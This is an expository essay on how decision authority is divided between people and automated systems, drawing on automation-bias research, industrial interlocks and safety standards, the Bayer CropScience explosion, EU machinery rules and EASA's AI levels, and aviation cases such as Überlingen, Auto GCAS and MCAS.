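In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators then spend much of their time on tiring monitoring and get little practice at the job, yet they must take over when the machine can't handle a situation. They therefore need more training than before, even though the machine does most of the work.

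A confidence rule produces this situation directly. The refund clerk stops seeing clear receipts and gets only the torn, faded and contradictory ones. He may lose his sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which he needs to recognise an odd one. Under Reyes's list, he still decides all the large claims, easy and hard, so he stays in practice with them. But each time she adds an entry such as one for well-documented television claims, his remaining work becomes more like what a confidence rule would leave him.

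Researchers have little direct evidence about how much skill people lose in such arrangements. None of the studies in Johnson's review measured skill loss over the long term. Two tested people on manual work after they had used adaptive automation. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

Any loss of skill would change where the threshold should be set. Suppose the clerk used to get one $500 claim in fifty wrong, which put the software's threshold at 97%. If lack of practice raises his error rate to one in ten, the same formula gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.01, or 89%. The software should then decide more claims alone, which leaves the clerk with even less practice. Each step reduces the expected cost given his current skill, but the shop ends up with nobody who can do the job when the software fails.

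Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, such as a clerk approving a refund because the software proposed it, although the receipt has the wrong date. It also leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a fraudulent claim because the software didn't flag it. In an experiment with false engine warnings, every pilot who received an automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, even though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced power.

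Good automation can make this worse, because people learn to stop checking after a long run of correct answers. Ruff and Calhoun report that drone operators working with high automation missed a routing error that followed a series of reliable trials. Software reliability mattered less when people did more of the task themselves. Experienced air traffic controllers have made a similar mistake after a warning aid failed, and users of AI agents may do the same when they approve one action after another.

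Explanations are only a partial remedy. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that giving operators more information about the automation usually helps them use it accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. Adding a second reviewer may not help, since teams in one experiment did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had missed. Accountability seems more promising, because the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

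Suppose the software escalates the 150 claims it is least sure about, and its proposed answer is wrong on 45 of them. If the clerk accepts nine in ten of the proposals without looking and gets the others right, about 40 of the 45 mistakes go through. At $5 a review, the shop has spent $750 to catch four or five mistakes, even though a good threshold sent the clerk the right claims. This couldn't happen in Fügener's experiment, because people labelled the images without seeing the AI's answer.

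The large claims that a permission list sends to the clerk pose the opposite problem, because most are fine and he learns to expect that the next one will be too. The same expectation weakens his weekly checks, which Reyes relies on to decide whether to keep an entry or raise its limit. It weakens random checks of a confidence rule just as much. If six of 200 sampled payments are wrong when the owner expected one, a clerk who misses half of the errors will report three, and the owner may put that down to bad luck.

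Reyes can measure the clerk's checking as well as the software's accuracy. She could have him decide some claims before he sees the software's answer, including a random share of ordinary ones to keep him in practice. She could also plant claims with known mistakes among the payments he rechecks. If he catches 12 of 20, she should assume his weekly figures leave out about two in five mistakes, and wait to raise any limit that depends on those figures.

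## What does factory and process automation show?

Reyes can study a week of refunds before deciding whether to raise a limit. Factory engineers can't always learn that way, because a robot arm that moves at the wrong moment can kill someone the first time. They therefore settle most of a plant's decision rights before the machines run, and build the limits into the equipment as well as writing them down.

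### Modes, permissives, interlocks and trips

The broadest of these limits is the operating mode. A machine might have one mode for production and another for set-up, with different rules about what it may do and who may control it. Within a mode, a permissive is a condition that must hold before an action can start. An interlock blocks or stops an action when a condition fails. A safety trip shuts equipment down when a measurement reaches a dangerous level.

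A vessel at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had several of these controls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, described them after the vessel exploded in 2008. The vessel, called a "residue treater", used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, a chemical the plant used to make an insecticide. The reaction gives off heat, so the methomyl had to break down as it arrived instead of building up. The control system kept the feed valve shut unless the liquid was hot enough, the pressure was low enough and a pump was circulating the liquid. All three conditions were permissives, although the Board calls them interlocks, and many engineers use the words loosely.

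An engineer could say in advance exactly which readings would let the valve open, just as Reyes can say which refunds her list covers, so nobody needed to estimate how likely opening it was to be safe.

Plants also try to keep safety trips separate from ordinary control. An ordinary controller adjusts the heating all day, and operators often change its settings. If the trip relied on the same thermometer and computer, one fault could both overheat the vessel and disable the trip. The main international standard for safety systems in process plants is IEC 61511. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* includes a diagram from the standard that shows ordinary control, alarms that operators watch and automatic safety systems as different layers of protection. The standard's guidance, which India adopted as *IS/IEC 61511-2* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), has a chapter on allocating safety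 functions to these layers.

Bayer's new control computer held safety, operating and control interlocks in three different tables, separated by who could change them. Changing or bypassing a safety interlock took a password that the control-room operators did not have. The temperature and pressure conditions were safety interlocks, but the circulation condition was only an operating interlock.

### A robot cell from an open gate to a restart

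The European Union's new machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027, and its safety requirements cover each stage of stopping and restarting a machine. Suppose a robot welds car doors inside a fenced cell, and one door jams.

1. The robot is in automatic mode and welds without anyone's approval.
2. A technician opens the gate, and the interlock on it sends a stop command. If she could reach the arm before it stopped, the gate has to stay locked until the danger is over.
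3. She cuts off the robot's energy supply and locks the switch, so that nobody can turn it back on while she is inside.
4. She frees the door, leaves the cell, removes her lock and closes the gate. The robot doesn't move, because closing the gate satisfies a permissive but isn't a command to start.
5. An operator outside checks that the cell is empty and presses the start control.

The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. That would be hard to show for a cell large enough to walk into, since someone could be standing behind the robot when the gate closes.

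Sometimes the technician needs to watch the arm move while the gate is open. She then has to select a mode that disables automatic operation and moves the arm only while she holds down a control, under conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed. The manufacturer must fit a selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The employer decides who gets the key. A plant might divide the rights like this:

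| Who | May do alone | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in automatic mode | Weld the programmed parts | Run with the gate open |
| Anyone at the cell | Press the emergency stop | Restart the robot |
| Operator | Restart it after checking that the cell is empty | Select set-up mode |
| Trained technician | Move the arm slowly with the gate open | Run the production cycle with the gate open |
| Safety engineer | Approve changes to the interlocks | Change them without a record |

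Many more people can stop the robot than can start it. The regulation supports this by giving stop controls priority over start controls and requiring the emergency stop to work in every mode. An unsafe start can kill someone, which is far worse than the production lost to an unnecessary stop.

### Toyota's right to stop the line

Toyota applies a similar idea to quality. Its founder's father, Sakichi Toyoda, built looms that stopped by themselves when a thread broke, so one worker could look after many looms without weaving yards of faulty cloth. The company calls this principle *jidoka*. On its assembly lines, machines stop when they detect a fault, and a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader. If the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops.

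Unlike the loom, which had a fixed rule, the worker uses judgement, and she doesn't have to be 95% sure that something is wrong before she pulls the cord. This can make sense under Chow's formula, because even a small doubt justifies escalation when a review causes little loss compared with an undetected mistake. The line doesn't stop as soon as she pulls the cord, so the leader can deal with many problems while it is still moving, which keeps the loss from a review small.

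The practice depends on managers accepting some unnecessary calls. A worker who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait until she is more certain, even if the written rule lets her call sooner.

### When a safety case can count on an operator

Toyota's cord relies on a person noticing a problem in time. Process engineers have to decide how far they can rely on that when missing a problem could cause a fire or an explosion. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) explains how engineers treat operators under IEC 61511 and related guidance. An operator can start an accident by mistake, prevent one by responding to an alarm, or trigger an automatic shutdown by pressing a button. In the last case, the button, its wiring and the operator's training are all part of the safety function, and the plant has to validate them together.

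A response to an alarm counts as a layer of protection only if it meets four conditions. The person who responds must not be the one who caused the problem. They must have enough time to act before the process becomes unsafe. The alarm must be clear, with written instructions and trained staff, and the plant needs evidence that operators can respond reliably. Rajeshkumar M. says standards specify a response time of 10 to 15 minutes. If operators have only 10 seconds, the plant needs an automatic function.

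Even a response that meets every condition usually counts as no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, unless a study of human reliability justifies more. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly gives operator action a typical failure rate of one in ten, and one in a hundred at best. In the formula for learning to defer, this amounts to assuming that *q*, the reviewer's chance of error, is 0.1 until someone shows otherwise.

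An example adapted from Rajeshkumar M. shows how this credit affects the reliability required of an automatic trip. An operator closes the wrong valve on a tank about once in ten years, which could damage a pump and injure someone. The company will tolerate that outcome no more than once in a thousand years. If a colleague fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the trip is needed 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. It can then fail on no more than 0.001/0.01, or one in ten, of those occasions. If the company can't rely on the colleague to respond, the limit becomes 0.001/0.1, or one in a hundred, so the trip can fail only a tenth as often.

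This calculation lets a regulator audit the choice between a person and a machine by asking where the one-in-ten figure came from and whether anyone has timed the response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that alarms of this kind need more administration and documentation than ordinary ones. But the figure describes how operators perform on a type of task, so it doesn't change when one of them is exhausted or has 40 other alarms to deal with.

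Nuclear designers make a similar division based on time. Under Germany's 30-minute rule, automatic systems have to control a design-basis accident (one that the plant's designers must plan for) for the first half hour without relying on operators. Britain's nuclear regulator also expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops within about 30 minutes. These rules govern the plant's design and don't forbid operators to act sooner. They give operators time to work out what has happened before the plant's safety depends on their decisions.

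The nuclear industry also has standards for recording how it reached such divisions. IEC 61839 covers analysing a control room's functions and assigning them to people or machines. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guide NUREG-0711 covers how and why an applicant allocated functions. A record of the reasons, which Reyes's refund entry lacked, would let an auditor check whether an assumption behind the division still holds after the plant changes.

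### Machines that learn while they run

Assigning responsibility in advance is harder when a machine changes its behaviour after leaving the factory, as Matthias's lift did. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's regulation covers machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A welding robot may therefore learn a better path to a door, but it must not learn to enter the next cell or cut metal.

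The same section requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Together, these requirements set a fixed ceiling on the machine's authority, which no evidence gathered while it runs can raise. The robot could still use a confidence rule below the ceiling, for example to decide whether to pick up a part or ask for help, but even 99.9% confidence would not allow it to reach outside its movement space.

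The regulation also requires "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" for software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for a year. Records of interventions and safety software versions are kept for five years. An investigator could use these records to establish what the robot's safety system decided and whether anyone had altered it. Both sets of records, however, serve only to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The authority is a forum in Bovens's sense, but an injured worker would need another legal route to the data. If the investigation began 14 months after the accident, the decision data might already be gone.

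Under the European Union's machinery regulation, someone who supervises an autonomous vehicle remotely may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The vehicle must still perform its safety functions itself when it receives an order, and it can't operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), lists self-evolving safety components among the products that an outside body must assess before sale. The summary gives 14 January 2027 as the date of application, but the European Union later corrected this to 20 January. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

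The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. The amendment exempts most AI in machinery from direct application of the EU's AI Act. In return, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The limit on task and movement space will therefore apply about a year and a half before the deadline for the more detailed AI requirements.

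### How often people bypass safeguards

All these rules depend on working interlocks, but people often disable them. The DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, that Germany's statutory accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Among respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard in a company they worked for or supervised.

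The reasons have more to do with the work than with carelessness. Asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents chose troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% set-up and 51.1% repair. A technician doing these tasks often needs to see the machine move. If its designer provided no safe mode for that, she must either leave the job undone or disable the guard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the problem to machines that lack safe ways to do such work. A task missing from a permission list goes to a person, as it does at the refund desk, but in a factory that person may be able to do it only by breaking the rules.

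Managers often know about defeated safeguards. In the survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known of one, and only 16.9% could say definitely that none had. The survey compared companies where managers at least sometimes tolerated the practice with companies where they did not.

| | Managers tolerated it | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33.0% | 22.9% |
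| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident rate reported | 36.8% | 17.9% |

These differences can't show that tolerance caused the accidents. The same person reported both the tolerance and the accidents, and an accident may have revealed that a manager knew. The insurers also recruited respondents at trade fairs and through social media, and asked them for estimates instead of inspecting machines. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that manipulated safeguards are thought to cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, mostly with management's tolerance.

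It isn't clear whether bypassing is becoming less common. An earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), drew on about 1,000 experts and a detailed analysis of some 200 machines. The accident insurers' summary for DGUV reports bypassing on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, but KANBrief applies the 37% to protective devices, and the later survey describes the result as more than a third of safeguards on metalworking machines. The fall from 37% to 27% may therefore reflect a change in what the researchers counted. In the later survey, the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines, which gives little sign of progress in that sector. However, 57.3% of all respondents believed the practice had declined.

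When asked what would help, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine. These might remove some reasons for disabling a guard, but the interlock would then contain a confidence threshold, as the refund desk's check for unopened boxes does.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

Bayer's residue treater had the right interlocks, but people bypassed two of them. On August 28, 2008, the vessel burst and flew about 50 feet through the plant. The explosion and fire killed two workers, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigators Report Bayer CropScience Explosion Was Caused by Runaway Chemical Reaction* (2009).

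Bayer was restarting the plant after replacing the vessel and the control computer. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel partly with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it before letting in any methomyl, but they skipped these steps. The control-room operators bypassed the minimum-temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, even though they weren't meant to have the password. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. Methomyl therefore entered a vessel that couldn't break it down safely. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, the Board's final report lists the intentional overriding of the interlock system as a principal cause of the explosion.

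The operators had to bypass the interlock to start production because the vessel's heater was inadequate. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*, Bresland said that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it. He added that the operators had worked shifts of at least 12 hours, up to seven days a week.

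Investigators traced the temperature bypass to the control-room operators, the circulation bypass to the programmers, and the tolerance of bypassing to managers and engineers. This was possible partly because they could compare what people did with what the interlocks and procedures required. The most important decision was harder to trace. Staff admitted that they had never run the vessel on solvent alone, but couldn't explain who had decided to feed methomyl into it while it was empty and cold. The operating procedure they were using was an unsigned draft.

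Bayer's arrangement thus failed the test of authorisation. A manager who knew about the bypass and let it continue had in effect added an entry to the permission list without recording a name, a reason or an expiry date. An auditor who read only the official settings would have believed that the valve stayed shut while the solvent was cold. The plant needed a working heater and a way to authorise a temporary bypass, with a named approver and a time limit.

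The three interlocks also didn't measure the concentration of methomyl in the feed, a problem that better discipline would not have fixed. A solvent imbalance earlier in the process had raised the concentration to as much as 40%, when about 22% was normal. The vessel had no point where operators could sample the feed. Laboratory results from an earlier stage showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the staff, busy with faulty equipment, didn't review them.

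A system that combined all the evidence might have detected a problem and escalated. It might also have been confident and wrong, because many of the instruments were new and badly calibrated. People under pressure to produce bypassed the interlock, and they could have lowered the system's confidence threshold too. Neither the accident nor the German surveys show which rule would have been safer, because neither compares interlocks with a confidence rule. They do show that plants can assign decisions in advance and that investigators can check the assignment afterwards if bypasses leave a record.

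### Moving authority with the quality of information

In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) propose assigning authority in warehouses and ports decision by decision instead of fixing it at the design stage. They consider driverless vehicles that share a site with conveyors, cranes and manual stations under a central computer. The computer keeps a model of the whole site, but parts of it may be out of date. A vehicle sees less but has fresher information about what is in front of it. Whichever of the two has the better model for a decision would get authority over it.

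The answer depends on how recent and consistent the central model is, and on how well the computer can observe the equipment the vehicle is approaching.

| Central model | Equipment easy to observe | Equipment hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The vehicle follows the central computer | The vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
| Poor | The vehicle trusts its own sensors and must flag the case for escalation | The vehicle stops, escalates and waits for clearance |

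Authority can pass to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance of the equipment, when its sensor readings differ from the central model by more than a set amount, or when the central information is too old. This resembles a confidence rule because authority changes during operation with the quality of the system's information. But it uses the age and consistency of that information instead of an estimated chance of being right. Authority also moves only between two pieces of software, so in most cases no person receives the decision.

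Markaj and colleagues simulated two vehicles heading for the same transfer point. The central computer's model showed the point as ready while the point was still moving into position. With fixed central control, both vehicles acted on this error. The second committed itself after 12 seconds, and neither could finish its transfer. In the other run, the first vehicle came close enough after 7 seconds to take over authority. Its sensors corrected the central model, the computer held the second vehicle back, and both transfers succeeded.

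This is one scenario with two vehicles, and Markaj and colleagues set the thresholds by hand. They call it a qualitative demonstration and leave comparisons of throughput and deadlock rates to later work. The result also doesn't show that authority has to follow a live measure of information quality. A handover at a set distance from a partly automated transfer point prevented the deadlock, and an engineer could have written that condition into a permission list before the site opened.

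The proposal could still help with accountability. For each interaction, the software issues a token recording whether the vehicle or the central computer holds authority. It also classifies a deadlock by whether nobody had authority, authority was changing hands, or the parties were acting on conflicting information. If the site kept those tokens, an investigator could establish which system was in charge at a given second. Bayer's staff could not say which of the people who started the residue treater was in charge at a given moment. The investigator would also need to know who had set the distances and time limits that day, because Markaj and colleagues expect operators to loosen them as the vehicles improve.

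## What does aviation show?

A crew can't shut off an aircraft's power in flight the way a technician can lock off a welding robot's before entering its cell, so the crew and the machine have to share control while the aircraft keeps moving. Aviation authorities try to settle beforehand what the crew and the machine may each do, and when the arrangement fails, accident investigators publish a detailed account of why.

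### EASA's levels, schemes and patterns

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has described how it expects to divide work between people and AI. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper EASA published in March 2024, sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
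|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A (cooperation) | Acts within a division of tasks that people set beforehand | Oversees the system and can override it at any time |
| 2B (collaboration) | Works towards a shared goal, with a division of tasks that can change as they work | Oversees the system and can override it at any time |
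| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

Two further terms describe what a system may do within a level. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that people could ever give it, and the allocation pattern is the set it has at a particular moment. In EASA's example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might include moving the flaps, setting the thrust and engaging the autopilot, but nothing unrelated to altitude. While cruising, the system might manage only speed. During the initial climb, its pattern might grow to include the flaps, ailerons and thrust.

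The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At 2A, the pattern is also predefined, so the system resembles a permission list with different entries for each phase of flight. At 2B, the pattern is dynamic and can respond to events, and a designer could use a confidence rule to change it. The scheme would still set a fixed limit, like the one on a learning robot's task and movement space.

EASA treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, so at Level 2 the end user (the pilot, for example) remains accountable for the operation. It says that Level 3 will need separate consideration because the system receives full authority. In one of EASA's 2B examples, the AI controls speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. She doesn't interfere with the throttles, but she can override the system and must answer for the whole descent.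 Holding her accountable is reasonable only if she can tell that the speed is going warong while she still has time to correct it. Otherwise, she is responsible for the speed without having enough authority over it.

EASA also expects an applicant to document the division of tasks, the system's operating limits, and what happens when the system performs badly. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. For now, EASA won't accept machine learning in components at the two most safety-critical levels.

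### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has begun to turn these ideas into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications it drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the notice deals with AI assistance and human–AI teaming. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone pilots, describes the scope as Levels 1 and 2, excluding systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It also mentions dynamic task allocation among the design requirements.

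In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority and doesn't allow them to learn during operations. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and put the new version through a documented change process, so an investigator could at least establish which version was in use. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for individual areas of aviation.

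Level 3 appears in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published in June 2026 and opened to comments until 12 August. EASA's announcement (2026) says Level 3 allows operations with a remote or absent end user. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post about the draft, describes two ways to oversee such a system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system instead of a person.

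A second machine might catch errors that the first one missed, but some person or organisation would still have to explain why the two together were safe enough. An EASA (2026) paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant, including who remains responsible under advanced automation. That question could soon matter for air taxis, which may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without an onboard pilot supervising every operational decision, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026).

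Pilots' organisations want to keep more authority with the crew. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, says AI should offer a pilot options and "never a fixed outcome". But older automatic systems, built without machine learning, already do more than offer options.

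| System | What it may do | What triggers it | How the crew can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic collision avoidance (TCAS) | Tell the crew to climb or descend | Another aircraft is on course to come too close within seconds | By not following the instruction |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance (Auto GCAS) | Take control of a fighter, roll it upright and pull up | The aircraft is about to lose its last chance of avoiding the ground | With a switch on the control stick |
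| Airbus flight-envelope protection | Limit what the pilot's controls can make the aircraft do | The aircraft approaches a limit, such as the angle at which it would stall | Not with the stick, but by switching off sources of flight data |
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, as first sold | Move part of the tail to push the nose down | One sensor reports that the nose is too high relative to the airflow | With the trim switches, or by cutting power to the trim motor |

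### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

TCAS works only if both crews obey it. Each aircraft's computer tracks the other's transponder and estimates how soon the two would meet. At cruising height, it warns the crew about 48 seconds ahead and issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, about 35 seconds ahead. The two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite may move in the same direction as the other aircraft and hit it.

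On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute before they collided in its 2004 report.

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
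2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed.
4. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories on his screen, repeated his instruction to descend.
5. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

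TCAS had detected the danger and given each crew an instruction that would have separated the aircraft. The failure was in the rules for what to do when a controller contradicted TCAS. The BFU found that the international and national rules, the airlines' procedures and the manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Its crew had a defensible reason to obey the controller, while the other crew had been trained to follow TCAS.

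There had also been a warning seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made explicit that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller isn't responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. Unlike EASA's Level 2, the rule transfers responsibility at the same time as the right to decide.

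Later TCAS software also became better at detecting when one crew was disobeying its instruction, and at reversing both crews' instructions if necessary. This was useful because crews may not always follow a priority rule.

TCAS is a hard case for IFALPA's principle because a crew with half a minute to avoid a collision gains nothing from a menu of options, and would be in danger if it chose one that conflicted with the other crew's. Pilots can still refuse the instruction, so TCAS has less direct control than the other three systems, but its instruction takes priority over a human controller's.

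The BFU also examined air traffic control. The controller was covering two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone system, so German controllers who saw the danger couldn't reach him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Asking only whether the controller had the authority to separate the aircraft would have missed the people who left him without the staff and equipment he needed to do it.

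### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS takes a decision away from the pilot entirely, but only for a few seconds. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become so absorbed in a target that they don't notice the ground. A spoken warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, so the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS to fly the recovery itself. The Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014.

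The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot still has room to recover, the software does nothing. When almost no room remains, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers set strict priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. Preventing crashes came third because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. Waiting until the last moment also gives the system better evidence that the pilot isn't going to act, because early in a dive the computer can't distinguish an attentive pilot from an unconscious one.

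In one recovery over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

By July 2019, when the US military began installing it on the F-35, the system had officially been credited with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s. The count has risen since. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is uncertain if the pilot was only distracted and might have looked up in time, but there is little doubt if the pilot was unconscious. The count doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary.

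Auto GCAS follows a permission list with one entry, even though it predicts the aircraft's path. Engineers defined both the manoeuvre and its trigger before take-off. The software can't choose a different manoeuvre or control the rest of the flight. Its success is good evidence for assigning a machine a narrow emergency task in advance, but much weaker evidence for giving it broad authority over a whole flight.

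### Airbus's limits on the pilot

Flight-envelope protection changes what the pilot's controls can do, and it is available throughout a normal flight. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has designed its airliners so that computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In the usual mode, called normal law, the A320's computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees. They also limit its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

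Flight-envelope protection lets a pilot demand the most the aircraft can safely give without having to find the limit. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, and its captain landed the A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. It also found that a feature of the software had weakened his nose-up command in the last seconds, so the aircraft didn't reach its maximum angle of attack.

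An A320's stall protection depends on three sensors that measure angle of attack, and its computers reject one that disagrees with the other two. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight. According to the BEA, the French investigator, water had frozen inside two of the sensors and blocked them at similar angles. The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection, but it didn't activate because the sensors were stuck. The aircraft stalled and all seven people on board died.

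Six years later, two frozen sensors caused the opposite error. A Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao pitched nose-down because its computers wrongly calculated that it was close to a stall. The captain pulled back on the stick but couldn't fully cancel the nose-down command, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. After consulting engineers on the ground, the crew switched off an air data unit, which took the aircraft out of normal law and removed the stall protection. They landed safely in Munich. EASA then required airlines to give crews a procedure for switching off two of the three units in such an emergency.

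Crews also need to know when the protection is gone, because a pilot who has learned that pulling back on the stick is safe can be in more danger when that protection is lost. When Air France flight 447 lost its airspeed readings, the computers switched from normal law to a mode without stall protection. The BEA found that the pilots never recognised the stall that followed. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

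### MCAS and the limits of advance assignment

Engineers had defined in advance, about as clearly as anyone could, when the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could act on its own. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. It could act if the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was too high. It used no machine learning and did not estimate its own chance of being right.

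The third condition depended on one sensor. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the trim switches, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

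In its 2019 report, the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, listed several causes that were in place before take-off. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. The flight manuals and training didn't describe MCAS. An alert meant to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on this aircraft.

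The previous crew had met the same fault the evening before. They cut power to the trim motor and completed their flight, which shows that the override could work. But they left some of what had happened out of the aircraft's log, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

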